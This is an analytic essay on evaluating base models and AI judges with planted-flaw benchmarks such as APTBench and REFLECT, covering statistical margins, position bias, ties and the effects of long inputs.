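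When two models answer the same questions, a tester can learn more from the questions that only one model got right than from the total scores. Suppose model A gets 66 of 110 right and model B gets 55. If A alone is right on 28 questions and B alone on 17, the split is fairly close to what a fair coin would produce, so the gap could easily be luck. If A alone is right on 13 and B alone on 2, the gap is still 11 questions, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided less than 1% of the time. This comparison requires each model's result on every question.

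The margins in the table may also be too narrow. APTBench has about two choice sets for each research task, and a model that finds one report on semiconductor policy hard to judge will probably struggle with another from the same task. If the results within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 110 choice sets would provide about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the margin around 55% would grow from about 9 points to 11.

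Scores for single flaw types are much less certain than the score for all pairs together. REFLECT has 26 to 30 report pairs for each type, so one pair changes the score by more than three percentage points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. For all 200 pairs, the margin is about 7 points.

### Position and answer letters

The formulas assume that the position of the original doesn't affect the choice. Order effects, such as the preference for the first option, break this assumption, as does a preference for a particular letter, whichever report it labels. Letter bias is a particular worry with base models, because if both worked examples in the prompt have the answer B, a model may just continue the pattern and answer B.

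The damage depends on the answer key. A model that always answers A will score 25% if the original is equally often at A, B, C and D. If the originals happen to be at A in 35 of 110 sets, the same model will score 32%. With a balanced key, bias usually makes a good chooser look worse. One that answers A without regard to the reports in 30% of sets, and is right 90% of the time in the others, will score

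$$0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.705.$$

Shuffling the options once, before the test, keeps the original from always being in the same place, but it doesn't remove position bias or show how large it is. To do that, the tester has to give the chooser the same set more than once, with the options in different places. Two reports have only two orders, so the tester can use both, as *Time to REFLECT* does in its direct comparisons. Four reports have 24 orders, which is a lot of reading when the reports are long, but four rotations are enough to put the original at each letter once and show whether accuracy changes with its position. Qin and colleagues don't describe a second run in another order. They also truncate prompts that exceed a model's maximum length, so an option could lose some of its text because of its position.

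A tester who shows each set in several orders has to decide how to combine the answers. If the tester averages them, a random guesser and a chooser that always takes the first report both score 50% on pairs. A stricter rule gives credit only if the chooser picks the original in both orders. Under that rule, the chooser that always takes the first report scores 0% and the random guesser scores 25%. With four options shown in four rotations, a random guesser would pick the original every time in less than one set in 200. A score of 60% under the stricter rule is therefore a very different result from an average score of 60%. Under either rule, showing 110 sets four times each still gives a sample of 110 sets.

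### Ties

A judge that must choose one report by letter has to guess when it sees no difference, and some of its guesses will be right. A pointwise judge can give two reports the same score, and REFLECT counts that tie as an error.

Let $w$ be the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, $t$ the share of ties and $l$ the share in which the degraded report scores higher. REFLECT's accuracy is $w$. A judge whose scores have nothing to do with the flaws will have $w = l$, so its expected accuracy is

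$$w = \frac{1-t}{2},$$

which is 50% only if there are no ties. Suppose that a judge gives 8 out of 10 to 70% of reports and 7 to the rest, regardless of quality. Two reports tie with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and the judge's expected accuracy on pairs is 21%. In a set of four, the original wins outright only if it gets the 8 and all three others get a 7. The probability of that is $0.7 \times 0.3^3$, or about 2%, instead of 25%.

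A judge can therefore score below 50% without preferring the worse text. Consider a judge that scores the original higher in 40 of 200 pairs, the degraded report higher in 20, and both the same in 140. REFLECT counts only the 40 as correct, so the judge's accuracy is 20%. But in the 60 pairs where its scores differed, it favored the original two to one, which would be unlikely if it had no preference. Giving half a point for each tie, which is what a coin toss would earn on average, raises its score to 55%. The weakest judge on REFLECT's report pairs had an accuracy of 4.5%, or 9 pairs out of 200. That is far more likely to result from many ties than from a preference for flawed reports, though we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

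Counting ties as errors makes sense for testing whether a judge detects flaws, since a judge that gives both versions an 8 has detected nothing. But it makes scoring methods harder to compare. For records of an agent's work, one REFLECT prompt has the judge give a single mark from 1 to 10, while another has it give four marks from 1 to 5, which software averages. The average can take 17 values rather than 10, so exact ties may be rarer. Part of any advantage for the second prompt could come from its finer scale, even if the judge reads no more carefully. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately would show how much.

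## Results when base models pick the best of four reports

Qin and colleagues ran their report-selection test on 14 base models, none newer than 2025. The best model picked the original in about 95% of the English sets and 89% of the Chinese ones, while several did no better than guessing.

The table lists the models by English score. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Some models use only part of them for each token, and the figure in brackets is the number used. The last column comes from a shorter test in which the model picks the best outline for a report.

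| Model | Parameters, billions | Reports, English | Reports, Chinese | Outlines, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 (37) | 94.5% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 | 90.0% | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 (37) | 84.5% | 63.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 (32) | 57.3% | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 (3) | 54.5% | 45.6% | 63.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 (12) | 48.2% | 58.3% | 67.1% |
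| Kimi K2 | 1,000 (32) | 40.9% | 50.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 39.1% | 29.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 37.3% | 24.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 (17) | 34.5% | 26.2% | 50.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 | 33.6% | 28.2% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 28.2% | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 27.3% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 27.3% | 29.1% | 13.8% |
| Guessing | | 25% | 25% | about 14% |

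In Chinese, seven of the 14 models score between 17% and 33%, the range that guessing would usually produce. The models' ranking also changes with the language. GLM-4.5 is 27 points behind DeepSeek-V3 in English and 13 points ahead of it in Chinese, so the scores probably depend on more than a general ability to recognize a good report.

### Size

In the Qwen3 family, the English score rises with size, from 27% for the smallest model to 55% for the largest. Qin and colleagues argue that agent abilities emerge at a critical size between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The Qwen3 averages over all the deep research tasks fit this claim, jumping from 29% to 41% between those sizes and then rising only to 46%. Report selection follows a different pattern. In Chinese, the three smaller Qwen3 models score about the same as guessing, and only the 30-billion-parameter model clearly does better.

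Model size explains little of the difference in scores between families. Kimi K2 has about 28 times as many parameters as Seed-OSS-36B but scores 49 points lower in English. Gemma 3 27B is not much smaller than Seed-OSS-36B, but it scores close to chance in both languages.

### Long inputs

The outline test helps show what else might matter. The model sees a research question and seven outlines, one standard outline and six copies of it that a program has damaged by reordering, moving, deleting or adding steps. These questions are only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, while the report questions are at least 32,000.

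Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5 are about equally good at choosing outlines, but 33 points apart on English reports. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout choose the right outline more than three times as often as they would by guessing, but do little or no better than guessing on reports. These two models can evidently answer multiple-choice questions and recognize a badly organized plan. The length of the reports could explain their trouble, but the flaws may also be harder to see than those in a shuffled outline.

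The two DeepSeek models make a closer comparison because they are the same size. They score the same on outlines, and V3.1 leads by less than two points on the deep research questions with known answers. On reports, V3.1 leads by 10 points in English and 26 in Chinese. It also leads by 9 points on the English citation task, where the inputs are also very long and the model picks out the statements that a web page supports. This suggests that V3.1 is better mainly at using long inputs.

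*Youtu-LLM* (2025), a technical report on a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, provides further evidence about the smallest models. It gives results for six small base models on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They scored between 26% and 29%, where guessing would earn 25%. In a separate test, the same models found 75% to nearly 100% of the facts that testers had hidden in long texts. They could retrieve a fact from a long text, but they couldn't answer harder questions about the text. A model like that would probably fail to choose the best of four long reports even if it could judge short ones well.

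Some models may not have received the whole question. *Youtu-LLM* lists a maximum input of 40,960 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, which allows about 3,400 tokens, or roughly 2,500 English words, for each of the twelve reports in a prompt. Many deep research reports are longer than that.

Qin and colleagues say they truncate overlong prompts "from the head and tail part". If they cut off both ends, the model loses the unfinished sentence it has to complete. If they keep both ends and cut the middle, it loses a worked example and perhaps some of the reports it has to compare. They don't say how many prompts they truncated for each model, so a low score could partly reflect missing text.

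### The case of Kimi K2

Kimi K2's results are the hardest to explain. It has the highest average of the 14 models on APTBench's software tasks, at 53%. It also does best at choosing an agent's next step on research questions with known answers, in both languages, and it picks the right outline 79% of the time. Yet it finds the original report in only 41% of the English sets, fewer than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qin and colleagues offer no specific explanation.

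Kimi K2 may be poor at judging reports, but that seems unlikely to be the whole reason. It picks the correct software repair from a list 66% of the time, 16 percentage points more than the next best model, so it can tell sound work from flawed work in at least one field. But code and prose have different flaws, and the repair questions are shorter.

A weakness with long inputs would explain some of Kimi K2's other results, such as its 15% on the English citation task, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 54%. But Kimi K2 comes third on the Chinese version, where every model does badly, and it has the highest score at writing the next command in a long record of a software repair, where the prompts are in the same length range as the report questions. Such a weakness may matter less on the repair task because the most useful information is often near the end of the record, whereas choosing among four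 reports requires using text from all over the prompt.

Truncation or some other technical fault could also be responsible, but it would have to affect most of the sets. Suppose that Kimi K2 is right 90% of the time when the prompt works and guesses when it doesn't. If $x$ is the share of prompts that work, its English score implies

$$0.9x + 0.25(1-x) = 0.409,$$

so $x$ is about 0.24. The prompt would have to fail in three quarters of the English sets, and the same calculation gives about 60% for the Chinese ones.

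Another result suggests that such widespread faults are possible. GLM-4.5 wrote none of the 241 commands in the software-repair task correctly, while GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model from the same family, got 27% right. The larger model's complete failure looks more like a problem with the format or input than a lack of skill.

A simple control, which APTBench doesn't include, could separate some of these explanations. The tester would show the model four reports of the usual length, three of them on the wrong topic. If Kimi K2 still chose badly, the problem would be the length or the format rather than its judgement of quality.

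Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. To reach 95%, a model has to handle the length, understand the format and find some difference between the original and the degraded reports, so a model that scores 30% may have failed at any one of these.

### Training data

Qin and colleagues consider training data the most important part of preparing a base model for agent work. In their comparisons of similarly sized models, Qwen3-4B's average on the deep research tasks is 49% higher than SmolLM3-3B's, in relative terms, and GLM-4.5-Air's is 19% higher than Llama 4 Scout's. They suggest that these gaps are mainly due to whether the developers adapted the training data to agent work.

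The report selection results only partly support this. GLM-4.5-Air beat Llama 4 Scout by 14 points in English and 32 in Chinese, but Qwen3-4B got only four more English sets right than SmolLM3-3B, and four fewer Chinese sets. The models in each pair also come from different companies, which probably made many other different choices, including how much to train on long texts.

Training on agent data also tends to give a model practice with long texts, because records of an agent's work are long. Youtu-LLM reports that such records helped more when the model had already trained on long texts in general. It may therefore be hard to tell which kind of training explains a high score, even within one company's models.

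### Does the benchmark predict agent ability?

The main argument for APTBench is that its scores predict how well a base model will perform as an agent after post-training. To test this, Qin and colleagues compared base models' average APTBench scores with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. They found a strong positive correlation, much stronger than for general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

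We can infer little about report selection from this result, because the correlation is for averages over many tasks, with no separate figure for choosing reports. The correlation also becomes stronger without the longest tasks, which for deep research are report selection and citation.

The published scores show why dropping these tasks matters. The average for deep research covers eleven columns of results, four of which come from the two longest tasks. Averaging the other seven gives a different order for the five strongest models:

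| Model | All deep research tasks | Without reports and citations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.6 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 53.1 | 66.5 |

Without the long tasks, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrinks from 13 points to less than 3, and GLM-4.5 moves from fourth place to first. The long tasks lower the averages of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 most, and Qin and colleagues place the post-trained versions of both models in the top tier on SWE-bench Verified. The averages therefore fit the SWE-bench results better when the long tasks are excluded.

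Qin and colleagues think some models scored lower on these tasks because they handle long inputs less well. It may also be that choosing reports takes skills that fixing software doesn't. We can't tell from a coding test which explanation is right. They used one because deep research had no widely adopted agent framework or benchmark, and so no standard scores for comparison. A more relevant test would have the post-trained versions write reports on the same questions, then compare the quality of those reports with the base models' selection scores. Without it, the results show that some base models can pick out an original report, but not that those models will write better ones after post-training.

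The number of models is also small. Qin and colleagues examined twelve models when they showed that general tests predict SWE-bench poorly, and only six of those have APTBench scores. The margin of error of a correlation $r$ is easiest to calculate after converting it to

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r), \qquad SE(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

where $n$ is the number of models. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.99. Models from the same family are not fully independent either, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

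*PACE* (2026) uses a stricter check than APTBench. It predicts each model's score as an agent from 100 ordinary test questions, using a fit to the other models. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.78 on GAIA. It correctly identifies the better of two models on SWE-bench Verified 79% of the time. APTBench's correlation shows that two sets of scores rise together, but it doesn't measure how accurately APTBench would predict a new model's score.

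### Later use of APTBench

Tencent used APTBench to guide the training of Youtu-LLM, which has about 2 billion parameters. Several of APTBench's creators also worked on the model, so this was not an independent test. The team added tasks in mathematics and tool use and published an average for each field. On deep research, Youtu-LLM scored 38.6%, close to Qwen3-4B's 40.5% and well above Qwen3-1.7B's 28.5%.

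The number of questions indicates that the deep research average includes the 214 report sets, but *Youtu-LLM* gives no separate score for them. In one experiment, adding records of deep research to the training data raised the "action" score from 33.9% to 41.5%. That score covers both choosing reports and giving short answers, so the gain could come entirely from the short answers. No developer seems to have published a separate report-selection score since the original study.

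*Youtu-LLM* also compares versions of the model with and without a final stage of training on agent records. This stage raised the APTBench average by 13.7% in relative terms. After both versions received the same post-training, the average gain on six agent tests was 14.4%, which the team describes as a perfect match. But the individual changes range from a loss of 2.2% to a gain of 42.7%, and without the largest gain, on SWE-bench Verified, the average is about 9%. The comparison also covers only two versions of one model. Scores on GAIA and xbench, the two deep research tests among the six, rose by 9.0% and 8.3%, but neither test requires a long report.

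### Running base models as agents

Developers can also follow a base model's progress without multiple-choice questions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) measures how well a model predicts records of competent agents at work that it did not see in training. The measure is bits per byte,

$$\mathrm{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $B$ is the length of the record in bytes and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token $t_i$ after the ones before it. A lower value means a better prediction. This is cheap and sensitive to small changes, but the model still doesn't do any of the work itself.

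In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (October 2026), an overlapping team, Qin, Huang and colleagues, took a more direct approach. They argue that tests such as APTBench can't show whether a model explores its surroundings, checks its own work or tries something else after a failure. Their alternative, ASAP, gets base models to act as agents without changing the models' parameters. The model receives a log of another agent's first three steps and continues it by writing a thought and a command. Software runs the command and adds the result to the log, and the model continues for up to 30 steps. If the model repeats itself or submits its work before changing anything, it gets one hint.

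Two of the six models in the main ASAP experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5, also appear in APTBench. Their averages on APTBench's software tasks are nearly the same, about 42% and 40%. With ASAP and the same agent software, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt and GLM-4.5 solved 16%. GLM-4.5 can therefore write working commands, so its score of zero on APTBench's command-writing task looks even more like a technical fault. On BrowseComp-Plus, a deep research test with known answers, the two models scored 17% and 23%. No model writes a report in ASAP, so its results can't be used to check the report-selection scores.

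ASAP also followed one model through its training. The share of software tasks the model solved rose from 10% to 27% in the stage that introduced agent records. That stage also extended the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. Later stages used texts of up to 256,000 tokens but raised the share only to 31%, so very long texts added little by then, at least for fixing software.

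Even a direct test of a base model leaves much uncertain about how it will perform after post-training. Two base models, MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 38% and 34% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with ASAP. Their post-trained versions, which ran in the ordinary agent software, solved 74% and 49%. In a more controlled comparison, Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same brief post-training and found that the models' ranking didn't change. This would happen by chance one time in 24, and they treat the result only as a consistency check.

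## Results when AI judges compare sound and flawed long texts

When an AI judge scores a sound report and a slightly flawed copy separately, it usually fails to give the sound one a higher score. In REFLECT, the best of 14 judges scored the sound report higher in 47.5% of the pairs. Judges do better when they see only the altered passage, and in most experiments they do much better when they read the competing texts together.

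### REFLECT's scores by type of flaw

The judges in REFLECT are post-trained models, unlike the base models in APTBench. Six have open weights, which anyone can download, and eight are proprietary. The newest include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all released in the first half of 2026.

In the main experiment of *Time to REFLECT*, the judge marks each version separately on several dimensions, such as relevance and factual accuracy. A version's score is the average of its marks, and a tie between versions counts as a failure.

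The table sorts the seven flaw types into four groups. Relevance covers incomplete coverage and topical misalignment. Faithfulness covers bad citations, missing evidence and fabrication. The figures are percentages of pairs passed.

| Judge | Relevance | Faithfulness | Expression | Coherence | All 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39.7 | 51.8 | 43.3 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 65.5 | 46.5 |
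| GPT-5-mini | 34.5 | 44.6 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5 | 34.9 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3 | 37.3 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 | 30.1 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 37.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17.2 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.4 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 |
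| Gemma 3 27B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 6.7 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2 | 9.6 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 | 7.2 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Average | 26.5 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 39.2 | 29.6 |

The top three judges passed 95, 93 and 87 pairs, scores too close to rank them. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex benefits from its training for coding and tool use. But GPT-OSS-120B, a general model that anyone can download, did almost as well.

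Neither size nor general ability predicts the scores well. Qwen3-32B passed 25 more pairs than Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has seven times as many parameters, and GPT-5-mini did better than the newer and larger GPT-5.4. Some judges may produce fewer ties because they use a wider range of marks, but the published accuracies don't show whether this happens.

Ten of the 14 judges did best on coherence. The judges caught few grammatical errors, even though a judge can detect both contradictions and grammatical errors without outside knowledge or the cited sources.

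### Very small flaws

It is fair to object that one grammar slip in a long report, such as "admit" for "admits", should not change a whole-number mark.

Suppose that a judge forms an exact opinion of each report, say 4.23 out of 5, and rounds it to a whole mark. A flaw deserves a deduction of $\delta$, which is less than one mark. If the exact values are spread evenly between whole marks, then

$$P(\text{the mark falls}) = \delta.$$

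If the grammar slip deserves a deduction of 0.05, a perfectly careful judge would pass only 5% of such pairs and tie on the rest. Averaging the marks for several dimensions doesn't help if the slip affects only one of them.

REFLECT's paired design supports ranking the original higher, however slightly, because the two versions differ only in the planted flaw. But it doesn't show that the difference is worth a whole mark, so a low score on the expression pairs is weak evidence that a judge reads carelessly.

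The objection is weaker for the other flaws. Recommending the wrong selenium compound to a farmer could easily justify a lower mark for accuracy, yet the judges passed about as few faithfulness pairs as expression pairs. If trivial flaws were the main cause of the low scores, we would expect expression to be clearly the worst category.

Planted flaws can also be easier to notice than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the same judge had a paired score of 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on a set of errors curated by physicians.

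### Whole reports and single passages

REFLECT also has judges score a short passage of the report, called a chunk, instead of the whole text. *Time to REFLECT* compares chunk scoring with whole-text scoring for four judges. Each judge is tested with a rubric, which here means a separate mark for each dimension, and with a single overall mark.

| Judge | Whole report, rubric | Chunk, rubric | Whole report, one mark | Chunk, one mark |
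|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 23.2% |

All four judges did better on chunks than on whole reports, and did best when they also had a rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was mediocre on whole reports, outperformed GPT-5.4 on chunks. A ranking of judges can therefore depend on how much text they read at once.

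One likely reason is that a flaw takes up more of a short text. Suppose a contradiction lowers a judge's score for a 200-word passage by half a mark. If the judge weighs every part of a 5,000-word report equally, the same contradiction lowers the report's score by only 0.02 marks. A judge may also read a short passage more closely.

The gain would probably be smaller in practice. In REFLECT, the altered passage is directly in front of the judge. A user with a new report doesn't know which passage to show, and has to have the judge check all of them. That creates more chances for false alarms. If a judge wrongly criticizes 5% of sound passages, it will criticize at least one passage in a flawless report of 25 chunks with probability

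$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.72.$$

REFLECT's accuracy depends on whether the original scores higher than its copy, so it doesn't measure false alarms of this kind.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at catching topical misalignment when they had the whole report. One such edit, in a report on what drives Ethiopian universities to adopt digital technology, replaces a discussion of institutional readiness with a sentence about the design of learning software. The new sentence is fluent and still concerns digital education, so it looks out of place only beside the user's question and the rest of the argument.

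Chunks worked better for missing evidence, poor expression and, more surprisingly, incomplete coverage. REFLECT's coverage edits leave out details within a passage. For example, one edit reduces an explanation of how an investment model combines market data with an investor's own views to a statement that the model combines them. A judge can see that this is thin without reading further, but couldn't tell from any single chunk that a whole section was missing.

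Rubrics raised accuracy on reports for all four judges, whether they read chunks or whole texts. The largest gain was 33.7 percentage points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on chunks. A rubric may direct the judge to citations or evidence that it would otherwise pass over. It may also help by producing fewer ties.

Rubrics sometimes lowered accuracy on records of an agent's searches and reasoning. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single steps fell from 34.3% to 21.4% with a rubric. On whole records of reasoning, it scored 0% with or without a rubric, which suggests a great many ties.

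*Time to REFLECT* also asked judges to write out their reasoning before giving marks. This increased the benefit of rubrics mainly for the stronger judges, and mainly on reports. The effect was mixed on records of an agent's work, perhaps because the judge must track evidence across many steps while applying several criteria.

### Several flawed versions at once

In the best-of-N test in *Time to REFLECT*, the original has to outscore four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy is lower than on single pairs for both reports and agent records, but it falls less for reports. The paper plots these results without stating the percentages.

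Accuracy inevitably falls somewhat as rivals are added. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that the drop is smaller for reports because they are more compact and easier to compare, whereas the evidence about an agent's work is spread across many searches and steps. This is plausible, but luck could also contribute. If all the rivals come from the 200 report pairs, at most 50 groups can have four or more rivals. With 50 groups, an accuracy near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

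A judge could instead read two versions together and name the better one. REFLECT includes this method, but *Time to REFLECT* reports the results only as points on a chart of accuracy against cost. The most accurate settings on that chart have the judge write out its reasoning before choosing between the two versions, and they are also among the most expensive. Other studies publish figures that show how large the difference between direct comparison and separate scoring can be.

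### Choosing directly and scoring separately

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long answers of five kinds: general questions, questions with supplied documents, chat, writing and mathematics. Each mathematics set pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. For the other four kinds, each set has one chosen answer and three rejected ones. The answers come from more than 15 models, and most of the rejected ones are from smaller models. GPT-4o scored the answers against criteria written for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen answer was better than each rejected one, so the label "best" reflects the opinion of two AI judges.

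Huang and colleagues tested six models as judges in two ways. In selection, the judge reads all the answers and picks the best. In scoring, it rates each answer separately, and a tie with any rejected answer counts as a failure.

| Judge | Scoring | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 58.9% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 73.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 69.2% |
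| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 60.9% |

Guessing would be correct about 32% of the time across this mixture of pairs and sets of four, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than chance when it scored answers and far better than chance when it selected one. On questions with supplied documents, its accuracy was 6.8% with scoring and 69.4% with selection. It could evidently tell many of the answers apart, and Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to judges giving different answers the same score.

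Claude Opus 4 may be an exception. Its published average scoring accuracy is 58.9%, but its published accuracies for the five tasks range from 66.4% to 82.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the task figures are right, its average is about 73%, and it is almost as accurate when scoring answers separately as when comparing them.

Scoring answers separately can work when the judge is a sequence classifier, a language model modified to output a number instead of text. The number has many decimal places, so ties are rare. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier with 3 billion parameters, had the highest overall accuracy in *Long-form RewardBench*, 74.9%, even though it scored each answer separately.

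These results don't carry over fully to research reports. The chosen answers in *Long-form RewardBench* were longer on average, at about 3,200 tokens against 2,700, so a preference for length would have helped a judge pick them. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used real reports and kept those in each set within about 10% of each other in length. The same small classifier chose the better report in only 64% of these pairs, while GPT-4.1 did so in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 82% by comparing the reports directly.

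Liu and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they compared reports than when they scored them, by an average of 24.8 points on pairs, 26.0 on sets of three and 28.4 on sets of four. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, for example, was right on 81% of pairs when comparing and 53% when scoring. The scores bunched at 80 and 85, so ties can occur even on a scale from 0 to 100.

The result of a direct comparison can depend on the order of the reports. Changing the order shifted accuracy by as much as seven points in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. A forced choice can also produce a winner when the judge has no clear preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on pairs of answers whose scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The judges still picked winners, but on many questions they picked a different one when asked again.

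Planting a flaw helps with this last problem because a judge whose choices are only noise will pick the original about half the time. When a judge compares two real reports with no known answer, the same noise can look like a preference.

### Length and the position of the error

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested how length affects a judge. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a piece of harmful content into one copy of each answer, and a similar statement that was true or harmless at the same place in the other copy. Any interruption caused by inserting a sentence would therefore appear in both copies.

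The number of insertion points grows with length, with one for each 1,000 tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens has one and an answer of 8,000 has eight, which makes 36 points over the eight lengths. The total of 7,200 pairs is what results from one pair per point, for 100 instructions and two kinds of error:

$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 8) \times 2 = 7{,}200.$$

If so, each flawed copy has one error, and the error is a smaller part of the text in longer answers.

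Huang and colleagues ran this test on two judges, GPT-4o and an older Skywork classifier with 8 billion parameters, and published the accuracies as heat maps. GPT-4o did relatively well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and generally less well as the answers got longer. It missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. Researchers had already found the same pattern when language models look for facts in long texts.

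The classifier's accuracy depended much less on length. It was best at catching errors near the end of a text, whatever the text's length. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to give more weight to later text because it was trained on pairs that begin with the same instruction and then differ in the answer.

A flaw's position could therefore affect scores on degraded reports too. APTBench calls for readability flaws in three paragraphs from the middle of the report, where GPT-4o was weakest. Benchmark builders could test for a position effect by planting the same flaw at the beginning, middle and end of different copies. The results cover only two judges, both from 2024, which is too few to predict how position affects others.

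Errors that involve two distant passages seem harder still. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research manuscripts and had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, write peer reviews. Nearly all of the errors contradicted something elsewhere in the manuscript. The models saw one manuscript at a time and had no sound copy for comparison. They found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the manuscript's claims.

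With the ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral Large detected 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, a mistake a reviewer can spot within a single sentence. Pixtral Large detected 36% of the altered numbers that conflicted with another value in the paper, and Qwen2.5-VL detected about 1%. Neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show that it rises.

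*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how the length of the source material affects a judge's accuracy. The judge received a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two answers, and had to choose the better answer. With contexts below 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and the best, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, was almost always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges in the experiment fell below 50%, the rate for guessing, and none consistently recovered at greater lengths.

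In *LongRM*, some judges did worse than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 0% on long reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens. Judges often replied in the wrong format, and some gave explanations that contradicted their own choices. A low score can therefore mean that a judge failed to follow its instructions, even if it could have judged the answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest proprietary model in *LongRM*, chose correctly in 65.4% of pairs on long-document questions. But it put three answers in exactly the right order only 14.4% of the time, below the one in six expected from guessing. Additional training helped smaller models. For example, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first on examples of long-context judging and then to give choices that matched its explanations, which raised its average over all tasks from 31.3% to 43.9%, compared with 37.5% for guessing.

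This is a problem for anyone who wants a judge to check a report against its sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found by experiment that only the text's own source material helped judges. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. For a long report, the right sources may be far longer than 4,000 tokens. Showing the judge one passage at a time, with only the source it cites, would keep the input short but would not help with flaws that depend on the whole report.

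### Newer judges

The strongest results on texts with planted flaws come from models released after REFLECT. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and others on 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. Each pair contains a proposal describing an experiment from a published paper and a copy edited to add a flaw in its method, such as a comparison in which one system gets more tuning than the other. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text.

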